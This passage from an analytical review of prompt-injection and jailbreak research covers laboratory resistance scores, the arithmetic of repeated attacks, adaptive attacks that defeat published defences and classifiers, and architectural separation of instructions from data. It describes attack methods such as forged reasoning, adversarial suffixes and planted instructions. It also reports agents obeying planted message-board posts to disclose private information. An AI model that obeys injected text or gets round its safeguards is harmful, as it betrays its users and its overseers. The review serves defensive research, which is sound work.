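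The more important dispute is whether the confusion comes from the architecture or from the training data. In ordinary training, text written in a user's style nearly always has a user tag, and reasoning nearly always has a reasoning tag, so a model loses almost nothing by treating style and tag as one signal. If the data is the cause, the remedy is more training on text whose style and tag disagree, and StruQ and SecAlign are early attempts at this. Ye and colleagues, who measured four models of 20 to 120 billion weights, leave this possibility open and list how to achieve a clean separation, through design or training, as an unanswered question. Running role probes on a model before and after adversarial training would show whether the training had changed how it represents sources or had only taught it to recognise more attacks.

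Their distinction matters in practice because memorisation makes a model less useful in ways that better representation of sources would avoid. If a model learns to distrust any passage that reads like its own reasoning, but cannot distinguish its own reasoning from an imitation, it has to distrust both. Similarly, a model that checks every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse one from its user.

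Attacks with forged reasoning became much less effective between 2025 and 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks of this kind, which succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the middle of 2026. The weakness that Ye and colleagues measured therefore varies among models that receive all their input as a single sequence. The published rates are not enough to determine whether OpenAI changed how the model represents the source of text or trained it to be suspicious of forged reasoning.

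A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on how it tested the model, is a hint that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to injected instructions came from recognising familiar patterns. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task on a computer that had no internet connection but could reach a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged agents to misbehave, for instance by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 52 per cent of runs, although it resisted about 96 per cent of the indirect injections in OpenAI's standard tests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, found the board as often but never complied, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol complied in 11 per cent of the runs in which it found the board. OpenAI classes this behaviour as unintended communication between agents and had repeatedly revised the test to provoke it, so the rates are a poor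 guide to normal use. But the posts had no more authority than an instruction hidden in a web page, and GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to such instructions did not extend to the posts.

### Scores from the laboratories

OpenAI tests direct and indirect injection separately, using automated attacks from GPT-Red for both. The score is the average share of queries in which the model resists the attack.

Direct attacks now almost never succeed in these tests. TechRepublic puts GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in August 2026 at about 0.05 per cent, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.99 per cent of direct attacks. Resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 per cent for Astra, so failures fell from about one in 27 attacks to one in 476. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

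The cheaper models in the GPT-6 family do less well. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent on direct attacks and 97.13 per cent on indirect ones, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna scored 95.80 per cent on indirect attacks. Cross takes the indirect figures from the blog CellCog's reading of OpenAI's safety report of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). By these figures, GPT-6 Luna failed against 4.20 per cent of indirect attacks, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna failed against only 2.94 per cent in the August results. Unless the test became harder in between, the newer Luna is weaker.

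The gap between direct and indirect scores is too little evidence for Cross's conclusion that an agent has no means of telling a fetched document from a command. The two tests use different attacks and settings, and a model without that ability would probably not resist 97 per cent of indirect attacks.

OpenAI also published results from Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions and sells security testing. Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in the first part of 2026 on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test is harder than the internal one because it allows repeated attempts and humans devised its scenarios. It may still understate Astra's vulnerability, since people wrote the attacks months before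 its release and could not adjust them to it.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 5 February 2026, reported attack results separately for each setting. When the agent operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. No attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment. Newer Claude models have done better, including Claude Opus 5, which blocked 129 browser attacks, but the February figures still show how the chance of success grows over a long series of attempts.

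### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If attempts are independent, even a high resistance score wears down quickly. At 97.13 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 24 attempts is

1 − 0.9713²⁴ ≈ 0.50

or even odds. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

| Model and test | Resistance per attempt | Attempts for even odds | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
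| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | 96.23% | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect | 97.13% | 24 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect | 99.79% | 330 | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 99.99% | 6,900 | 1% |

By this measure, the seemingly small increase from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent multiplies the attacker's work by 18.

Anthropic's figures show how inaccurate the formula can be. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6 per cent on the eighth attempt, and success would be almost certain by the 200th. In Anthropic's test, the success rate took 200 attempts to reach 78.6 per cent.

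The likely reason is that an average hides differences between cases. A failure rate of 2.87 per cent could mean that every scenario fails that often, or that 2.87 per cent of scenarios always fail and the rest never do. In the first case, an attacker can succeed in any scenario by trying enough times. In the second, repeating an attempt in the same scenario doesn't help, but an attacker who finds a weak scenario will succeed there every time. Real models fall somewhere in between. Attempts also depend on one another when an attacker reuses the same idea, since whatever made the model reject it once will probably make it do so again.

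An attacker can improve an attack by learning from failed attempts, and he need not make those attempts on the target. He can practice on his own copy of the same model, where the operator doesn't see the failures, and send only the version that worked. The operator might then see a single attempt with a much higher chance of success than the published rate for one attempt.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

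In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated search, reinforcement learning, methods that use the model's weights, and human testers, and adapted each attack to the defence it faced. Most of the defences, including Spotlighting, StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign, failed more than 90 per cent of the time. In a contest with more than 500 participants, human attackers eventually broke every defence they were given.

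These results suggest that the low attack success rates in the original papers on spotlighting and SecAlign do not hold, at least against an attacker with time and skill. A defence that forces an attacker to run hundreds of trials is still useful, because many attackers will not make that effort. The team tested research defences, mostly on smaller or older models, before OpenAI had trained its models against GPT-Red.

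A public competition run by Gray Swan gives a better picture of products in use. The paper reporting it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. The competition covered 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

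The 100 per cent and 0.5 per cent success rates are compatible because they are measures of different things. Nasr and colleagues looked at whether any attacker eventually succeeded, while the other competition's rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded. With an average of about 21,000 attempts per model, a rate of 0.5 per cent means roughly a hundred successful attacks per model.

OpenAI has since tested an automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the competition's scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on. It succeeded in 84 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers. This supports premise 4, because others can build similar attackers, and competitions between people will increasingly underestimate what a determined attacker can do.

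### Whether falling rates make the weakness manageable

Failed attacks are the best evidence that the weakness is becoming manageable. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret by email from a test agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the true success rate would almost certainly have been below 0.05 per cent. Willison thinks the laboratories' training appears to make these attacks much harder, and says the result fits what he has seen himself.

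Yet 17.8 per cent of first attempts against the same model succeeded in Anthropic's own test. The agent in the challenge had explicit rules against revealing secrets or running commands from emails, while Anthropic's test used stronger attacks on an agent that worked through a screen. Neither figure measures the model's vulnerability in general. An operator can fairly infer that attacks rarely succeed when the task is narrow, the rules are clear and the attackers are ordinary, but not that the same model will be safe in another product.

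New models are not always more resistant to attack than earlier ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw these November models become less resistant to jailbreaks and then changed how readily they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks involve users misusing a model rather than injected text, but models gain resistance to both through training and can lose it the same way. High scores can also hide a loss of usefulness. In *AgentDyn*, one filter stopped nearly every attack but left the agent unable to finish a single task.

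The protection a low failure rate gives also depends on the number of targets. Suppose an attacker emails a million people whose assistants each have a 0.21 per cent chance of obeying the email, which is Astra's failure rate in the indirect tests. The expected number of victims is 2,100, compared with 37,700 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, but 2,100 is still enough to reward an attacker who can empty their bank accounts. Because the assistants share weights, a given email may work on almost none of them or on a large share at once, so the average understates the danger from an attacker who tests emails in advance and sends one that works on many.

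Training has therefore made the route of attack in premise 1 unreliable, where it was once nearly certain to work, but it does not enforce the boundary between instructions and data. Premise 4 also still holds, though attacks now take more effort. That extra effort may already be enough protection for an assistant that can do little harm. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. An operator whose agent can move money or publish software would need to know that probability for attackers who choose their moment and target.

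## Whether jailbreaks come from the same weakness as injected instructions

The shared-channel argument concerns text from people who have no authority over a model. Writers often extend it to jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the model's user. Pant and colleagues, for example, trace injected web text and a well-known jailbreak technique to the same architectural flaw. If they are right, a model that kept instructions and data apart would resist both kinds of attack. Users could still jailbreak a model that separated the two perfectly if jailbreaks have another cause.

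### What a record of the source would settle

If every token carried an unforgeable label identifying its author, and the model always took the label into account, the hidden sentence in the job candidate's CV would do no harm. But if a user asks how to make a nerve agent and presents the request as part of a story, the label correctly identifies the user, who is entitled to make requests, and the model still has to decide whether to grant this one.

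*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* draws the line in the same place. In an indirect injection, the source of the command has no authorisation. In a jailbreak the source does, but the objective is one the agent may not pursue for anybody. Siu and colleagues write **O** for the set of permitted objectives and o₀ for the user's objective, so a jailbreak is a case where

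o₀ ∉ **O**

This definition does not depend on how the request reached the model. **O** is the difficult part because nobody can list every permitted objective in advance, and a user who wants something outside the set can describe it as something inside it.

Direct prompt injection falls between these cases, since the user may give instructions but ranks below the operator. Labels help when the user's instructions plainly conflict with the operator's, as when a user asks for a system prompt that the operator wants kept secret. *SoK* (2026), a review of injection techniques, adds the examples of a support bot that recommends a competitor and a translation tool that writes code. Such attacks break only one application's rules. By contrast, a user can jailbreak a model that has no system prompt, where there is no operator instruction to override.

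Schneier and colleagues describe injection as the way in and jailbreaking as the next step, much as an intruder with an ordinary account might then obtain an administrator's rights. A single planted email could carry text for both steps. Separating instructions from data might stop that email from working, but it would not stop a user from typing the same jailbreak into the chat.

### Two explanations from 2023

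The most influential account of why jailbreaks work is Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023). The attacker they considered could type messages but could not change the system prompt or the earlier conversation, so the source of the text was never in doubt. They tested 30 methods on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three best methods worked for 96 per cent of requests on GPT-4 and 99 per cent on Claude.

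Their first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, the user can demand an answer under rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 complied with 25 per cent of the requests under these rules, and with none when the researchers reversed them.

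Wei and colleagues trace this conflict to the training objective. OpenAI's method at the time rewarded answers that people preferred but penalised the model for drifting too far from its earlier self. In simplified form, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answering prompt x with y, π₀ is the model before this stage, KL measures how far the two models differ, and β sets the price of differing. If training succeeds completely, the odds that the model complies (c) instead of refusing (f) are

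π(c | x) / π(f | x) = [ π₀(c | x) / π₀(f | x) ] × exp( [ r(x, c) − r(x, f) ] / β )

If the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for complying by 10β, the odds of compliance fall by a factor of about 22,000. But if an attacker finds a prompt that the earlier model would comply with a million times as often as it refused, the trained model still complies with odds of about 45 to 1. Developers can raise the reward for refusing that prompt only if they anticipate it. The arithmetic is the same whether the prompt x shares a channel with other text or has its own.

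The second explanation is mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than a model learns to read in its initial training. When Wei and colleagues put requests into a common computer encoding and asked for answers in the same encoding, GPT-4 complied 34 per cent of the time. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied 3 per cent of the time, mostly because it could not read the requests.

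*Jailbroken* calls jailbreaks "inherent to how models are currently trained", which is a claim about objectives and data. Because the companies kept their training private, Wei and colleagues could test its two explanations only by checking whether attacks based on them worked.

### How the explanations have held up

Later researchers have mostly refined this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) relates the failures to the domains of language that training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that techniques a model blocks individually can succeed when combined, and presents this as evidence for mismatched generalisation. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because combining techniques may also put more pressure on competing objectives.

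Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide better evidence on the effect of scale. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five science benchmarks and measured how much the models' scores fell. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 per cent of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, using its maximum amount of reasoning, lost 7.7 per cent. The losses differed partly because larger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. This confirms Wei and colleagues' prediction that a model's abilities give attackers more methods to use. Because the study measured the quality of the answers, it does not show that larger models comply more often.

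Training has improved refusals a good deal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. This does not contradict Wei and colleagues, who argued only that scale alone would not be enough. Astra still refuses jailbreaks much less reliably than it resists indirect injections, where its rate is 99.79 per cent. The tests use different attacks, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect a gap in this direction if ranking sources is easier to learn than judging requests.

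### Strings that carry no meaning

In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed that software can find strings of apparent gibberish that, when added to a forbidden request, make a model comply. The same strings worked on several models. They don't rely on a clever story or a false claim of authority, so their success suggested that refusals were fragile in a more general way.

Pant and colleagues count these strings, called adversarial suffixes, as a failure of the shared channel. They are right that the suffixes violate Semantic-Faithful Control, a property defined in their paper, because the suffixes change the model's decision without changing the meaning. But the user wrote both the request and the suffix, so labeling text by its source would not distinguish them. A model with a separate input for users would still have to read that input and decide whether to comply. Image classifiers, which take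 no instructions, have a similar weakness.

### Sorting jailbreaks by whether the source matters

Many jailbreaks mix several techniques, but the main kinds respond differently to a reliable record of who wrote what:

| Kind of jailbreak | What the user does | Would a reliable record of the source defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged source | Imitates the system prompt, an earlier reply or the model's reasoning | Largely |
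| False context | Claims a profession or presents the request as fiction | No, though proof of identity would expose some false claims |
| Pressure on the answer | Demands a form that leaves little room for refusal | No |
| Disguise | Encodes the request or splits it into harmless-looking parts | No |
| Searched string | Adds characters that software found by trial | No |

Jailbreaks that forge the source of text are a substantial category. Ye and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to six OpenAI models from 2025. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time. When the user's message also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate passed 80 per cent on three models and was between 17 and 52 per cent on the other three, all from the GPT-5 family. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones.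 Rewriting the forged passages in a different style cut the average success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent roughly indicates how often such arguments succeed when they no longer sound like the model's own thinking, and separating instructions from data would probably not prevent those successes.

*Jailbroken* also shows that a jailbreak's success can depend on its source. A text asking GPT-4 to play a malicious character failed on all 32 requests when sent as a user message, but the same text succeeded on 53 per cent when placed in the system prompt. A user who could convincingly forge a system prompt would therefore gain a lot. However, application developers may legitimately write the system prompt, and labelling its source correctly does not stop a developer who is the attacker.

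One kind of jailbreak pressures the model to answer by asking it to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. GPT-4 complied with 22 per cent of requests after such an opening and 6 per cent after a neutral greeting. The model writes the phrase itself, so a record of the phrase's source would be accurate, even though the opening resembles a forged reply.

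### Classifiers that read the conversation

Developers have also made progress with classifiers, smaller models that check a conversation and can block it. Classifiers leave the shared channel as it is. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering fragments of a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the question.

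In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the question and answer together. Testers seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system. They found 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, where the old rate predicts about 4, so that difference could be due to chance. Across this system and two later versions, they found 8 in 993,000 queries, where the old rate predicts about 19. The improvement came from letting one model read both texts together rather than from separating them.

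The final version first applies a probe to the protected model's hidden states, then sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier. The system flagged one in 2,000 ordinary queries. In roughly 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across most forbidden requests in a field. Wei and colleagues had warned that a filter weaker than the model would miss requests that only the model could decode. A probe partly avoids this problem because it uses the protected model's own processing of the text.

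Experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate versions, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, presented an automated attack on the best-defended systems. When Zhu and colleagues ran that attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers, it evaded them in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and reduced the models' performance by less than 5 per cent. The test used only 25 harmful biology prompts, and Anthropic has other safeguards, such as monitoring for patterns of misuse. But the developers trained these classifiers to judge content, not to carry out users' requests, and a search still found text that misled them.

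The shared channel may cause some of the classifiers' failures, because a classifier that is itself a language model may sometimes follow instructions in the text it is meant to classify. In the same study, an attack that the researchers call a prompt injection evaded the classifiers 84 per cent of the time on two of three models.

Outside testers report that safeguards are stronger but still incomplete. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful aims. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study found more remaining weaknesses than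 overall averages suggest.

### Requests that divide reasonable people

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that pass suspicious requests to a less capable model. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, although the British institute had made early progress towards one. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on the model. Researchers at Amazon had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that showed how to exploit one of them. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality, and restored it on 1 July.

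Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, since weaker models could do the same work, though the company has a commercial interest in calling the incident minor. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless in order to catch similar ones that are dangerous, and it places Amazon's prompts in this "safety margin". A new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags more ordinary programming work. The dispute was about how dangerous the work was and whether the model should have done it, not about who had written the prompts.

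Better judgement of text cannot resolve every such case. Someone hired by a company to break into its network and report the weaknesses may send a model exactly the same request as a criminal. Anthropic writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and it blocks most such requests until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. OpenAI likewise restricts Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to selected testers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk.

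Provenance matters here in a different sense than in the shared-channel argument. The request is already identified as the user's, but the model lacks facts about that person. Those facts have to come from identity checks and account records, and a separate input for instructions would not supply them.

The shared channel therefore explains why forged system prompts, replies and reasoning work, and perhaps why some attacks on classifiers do. The argument that most other jailbreaks are inherent rests on premises 3 and 4, that training covers only some of the ways to phrase a request and that attackers can search for the rest. Those premises apply to any trained system that has to judge what users ask for. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and separating instructions from data would give it little reason to change that view.

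## Separating instructions and data inside the model

An application usually tracks whether text came from its operator, its user or a web page, but an ordinary language model receives this information only through role tags. Since 2024, several research groups have changed the network so that every token carries a record of its source. Attackers cannot forge this record in their text because the application supplies it separately. Some designs only label each token, while others also limit how much the model can attend to tokens from untrusted sources.

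### A learned offset for each source

The vector that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, called the token's embedding, is normally the same whoever wrote the token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, proposed adding a second vector that depends only on the source:

x = e(token) + u(source)

Here e is the usual embedding, and u is one of four vectors, for the system prompt, the user, outside data and the model's own output. Training adjusts these vectors along with the model's other weights. If they have 4,096 entries each, they add only 16,384 numbers to a model with billions of weights. Like datamarking, the offset indicates the source at every token, whereas a role tag indicates it only once.

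Researchers trained Llama 2 13B on ordinary instructions, then tested it on data containing hidden orders to print the word "hacked". When only special tokens separated instructions from data, the model resisted an average of 51 per cent of attacks across four kinds. Adding the offsets raised the average to 66 per cent. They also raised resistance from 7 to 40 per cent against the hardest kind, in which the injected text is written as if the model had already answered and then gives it a new task. Training on examples of injections made a bigger difference, and the model then resisted 99 per cent of similar attacks even without the offsets. Against less similar attacks, the offsets raised its resistance from 83 to 90 per cent.

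The offsets helped little on their own. In a wider test with 17 kinds of attack, the model trained only on ordinary instructions resisted about 25 per cent of attacks on average, whether it had the offsets, the special tokens or neither. It resisted 51 per cent with both. This is surprising because the offsets already identify the source of every token. The model probably relied on the plain-text headings that divided its input, which an attacker can imitate, and made little use of the offsets until special tokens replaced those headings.

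### Rotating the embeddings of data

In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues use a rotation instead of an offset. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a)

The pair (3, 1), for example, becomes (−1, 3). Both have length √10, and they are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The model rotates the embedding of every data token in the same way, so "invoice" and "bill" stay as close to each other as before. This lets the model reuse much of what it has learned about the meanings of words. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train.

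The researchers fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion weights on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, they trained versions with special tokens and a prompt explaining which text was data in the same way. They measured separation by whether a model follows stray instructions when they appear among its instructions but not when they appear in its data. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B), and most models remained about as useful as before. Wu and colleagues' offsets brought no consistent gain in this comparison.

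ASIDE also reduced the average success rate of indirect injections:

| Test | Special tokens and prompt | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA-text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA-code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45% | 36% |

The results behind the last average differ greatly between models. The rate fell from 45 to 8 per cent for Qwen3 8B and from 24 to 11 per cent for Mistral 7B. It changed by no more than 5 points for the other four models, and rose for one of them, Llama 2 7B. Qwen3's rate without ASIDE also varied widely between training runs, so part of its improvement may be due to chance.

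The average success rate of direct attacks fell by about 9 points on the TensorTrust and Gandalf tests and by 2.7 points on Purple, but did not change on RuLES. Every test consisted of a single exchange, and none used attacks adapted to ASIDE.

One experiment shows that the rotation itself causes some of the model's resistance to stray instructions. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 items with a stray instruction in the data and removed the rotation from that instruction alone. The model then carried it out almost twice as often. Even with the rotation in place and every token correctly labeled, it still carried out some stray instructions.

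The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell instruction tokens from data tokens using the model's hidden states. In ASIDE models, the classifiers were perfectly accurate from the start of the network. In the comparison models, they became reliable only after several layers. Ordinary models therefore represent the distinction, at least in these tests, but they still often treat data as instructions. ASIDE makes the distinction available in earlier layers, but the model still has to learn to use it.

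*Semantic Overlays* describes a labelling method that adds annotations to a model whose weights stay frozen. It reports that the model's separation score rose from 23.3 to 97.2 per cent, while its utility stayed at about 93 per cent. On TensorTrust, attack success fell from 50.9 to 8.5 per cent.

### Labelled data in the hands of an agent

A model with a high separation score may still be unable to do useful work with the data. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried ASIDE on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which can reason and use tools. Three of them had also worked on ASIDE. They tested eight ways of adapting it and chose the one that best balanced security and usefulness.

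The chosen ASIDE version did well on the separation test but solved only 9 of 95 tasks in AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks for agents. The original model solved more than 60 per cent. In 79 of the tasks, the ASIDE version never got any output from a tool. In one of the other 16, it read a bill that a user had asked it to pay, then wrote text that resembled a tool call but never made the payment. It also invented the contents of emails. For example, it summarised a property company's request for a marketing video proposal as a request about tax credits.

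The rotation seems to be responsible. With a lighter form of fine-tuning on the same examples, the model solved 64 per cent of the tasks without the rotation and 8 per cent with it. No attack on the chosen version succeeded in AgentDojo, but that version rarely managed to use tools, which limits the harm an attack could do.

Rotated data may still be suitable for agents. GPT-OSS-20B had learned to use tools with ordinary embeddings, and the retraining consisted of single exchanges without tools, so more suitable training might restore the lost abilities. For now, ASIDE's good results are for models that answer one request at a time.

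### Limiting attention by source

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, argue that labels alone are not enough, and that a model should also pay less attention to untrusted text. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers sort tokens into four "rings":

| Ring | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator's instructions |
| 1 | The model's own output |
| 2 | The user, and data the application trusts |
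| 3 | Untrusted data |

If rᵢ is the ring of token i, the token's starting vector is

xᵢ = e(tokenᵢ) + α u(rᵢ)

which is Wu and colleagues' offset with an adjustable strength α. The new element is a bias B in the attention score between positions i and j:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here q and k are the query and key vectors, and d is their length. Because attention takes the exponential of each score, adding B multiplies a token's weight by exp(B) before the model converts the weights into shares. If untrusted text would otherwise receive half of the attention at some position, a bias of B = −5 reduces its share to less than 1 per cent.

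B starts out strongly negative where the model's own tokens attend to ring 3, which limits the direct influence of untrusted text on the answer. It also starts out strongly negative where ring 2 tokens attend to ring 3, which limits how much information a user's later message can absorb from an untrusted document and pass on to the answer. Training then adjusts the values, which are the same in every layer. The paper overstates the result by calling it a "physical-level separation", because a finite bias only reduces attention. The weight would be exactly zero only with a bias of minus infinity.

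Zhang and colleagues trained four models in two stages. About 105,000 general examples taught the models to work with the new components, and about 60,000 further examples taught them to ignore ring 3. They gave a second copy of each model the injection training without the new components. The success rates of attacks on Llama 3 8B were:

| Attack test | Original model | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning with labels and bias |
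|---|---|---|---|
| Test set built like the training data | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GCG, adaptive | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe, adaptive | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the improvement, but the new components matter more when attacks differ from those in training. On Mistral 7B, for example, PI-Attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time after fine-tuning alone and 0.03 per cent of the time with the labels and bias. All but one of the published rates for DataSentinel are multiples of 1/58, which suggests that the test contains 58 attacks. If so, the true success rate could still be about 5 per cent despite the reported zero.

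GCG and NeuExe both use the model's weights to search for text that makes an injection work. Zhang and colleagues tried them only on Llama, and each time searched for one string that would work across many prompts. An attacker who tailors a string to each prompt has an easier task.

When the researchers set the bias to zero in the finished Llama model, attacks succeeded 72 per cent of the time on the test set built like the training data and 90 per cent on DataSentinel. Both rates are far worse than the original model's. The labels in the embeddings were still present and correct, but the model did not use them to resist the attacks, probably because the bias had hidden the injected text during training and the model never had to learn to disregard it. Removing a component from a finished model is a harsh test, and a model trained without the bias might have learned to use the labels. The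 result does show that this model's resistance came almost entirely from the bias.

### Labels that already identify the attack

In the injection training, Zhang and colleagues inserted a hostile instruction into a passage of data. They labelled the instruction ring 3 and the rest of the passage ring 2, the ring for the user and trusted data. The model could therefore ignore the attack and still read everything else.

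A real application rarely has such precise labels. In the recruitment example, the application can record that the candidate supplied the CV, but it can't identify which sentence is hostile. If it puts the whole CV in ring 3, the model can barely read the candidate's qualifications. If it puts the whole CV in ring 2, the model treats the hidden sentence the same way as the recruiter's request. To label only the hidden sentence, the application would first have to find it, and if it could do that reliably, it could delete the sentence instead.

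The paper recommends putting all outside content in ring 3 unless the application has reason to trust it. It acknowledges that the model then suppresses legitimate content just as it does injections, and suggests adding rings for different kinds of sources. More rings would help when one website is more trustworthy than another, but not when the same document contains both legitimate and hostile text.

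The tests do not measure this loss. Attack success is the share of cases in which the model follows the injected instruction, so a model that could not read the data would score zero. Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests that the user makes directly. Llama's answers were about as good as before, winning 48.8 per cent of comparisons with the original model's. But a model can do well on such requests without being able to use an untrusted document.

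Their jailbreak test has a similar problem. They took prompts written to elicit harmful answers and put them in ring 3 beside a harmless task. None succeeded, compared with 41 per cent on the original Mistral model. But in a real jailbreak the attacker is the user, whose text belongs in ring 2, where the model is supposed to act on it. The test shows that the model ignores harmful requests in untrusted documents, but it gives little evidence of how the model responds when users make such requests themselves.

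### Informing the model or restricting it

An unforgeable label marks where text came from, but it doesn't stop the model from following instructions in it. Blocking attention to the text limits its influence but also keeps the model from using the information it contains. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists typed regions of the context and attention that depends on provenance as research directions. It describes the challenge as making labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

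Shilov and colleagues measured the cost of blocking directly. They marked all tool output as untrusted, including the useful parts, and reduced the weight of every untrusted token in GPT-OSS-20B by the same factor throughout the network. They then tested the model under attack on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties:

| Weight of untrusted text, relative to normal | AgentDojo: tasks solved / attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks solved / attacks succeeded |
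|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% / 24% | 47% / 38% |
| 24% | 61% / 11% | 51% / 24% |
| 9% | 51% / 1.5% | 32% / 5.0% |
| 4% | 23% / under 0.4% | 3% / under 0.4% |
| Learned separately for each head | 62% / 1.7% | 46% / 3.9% |

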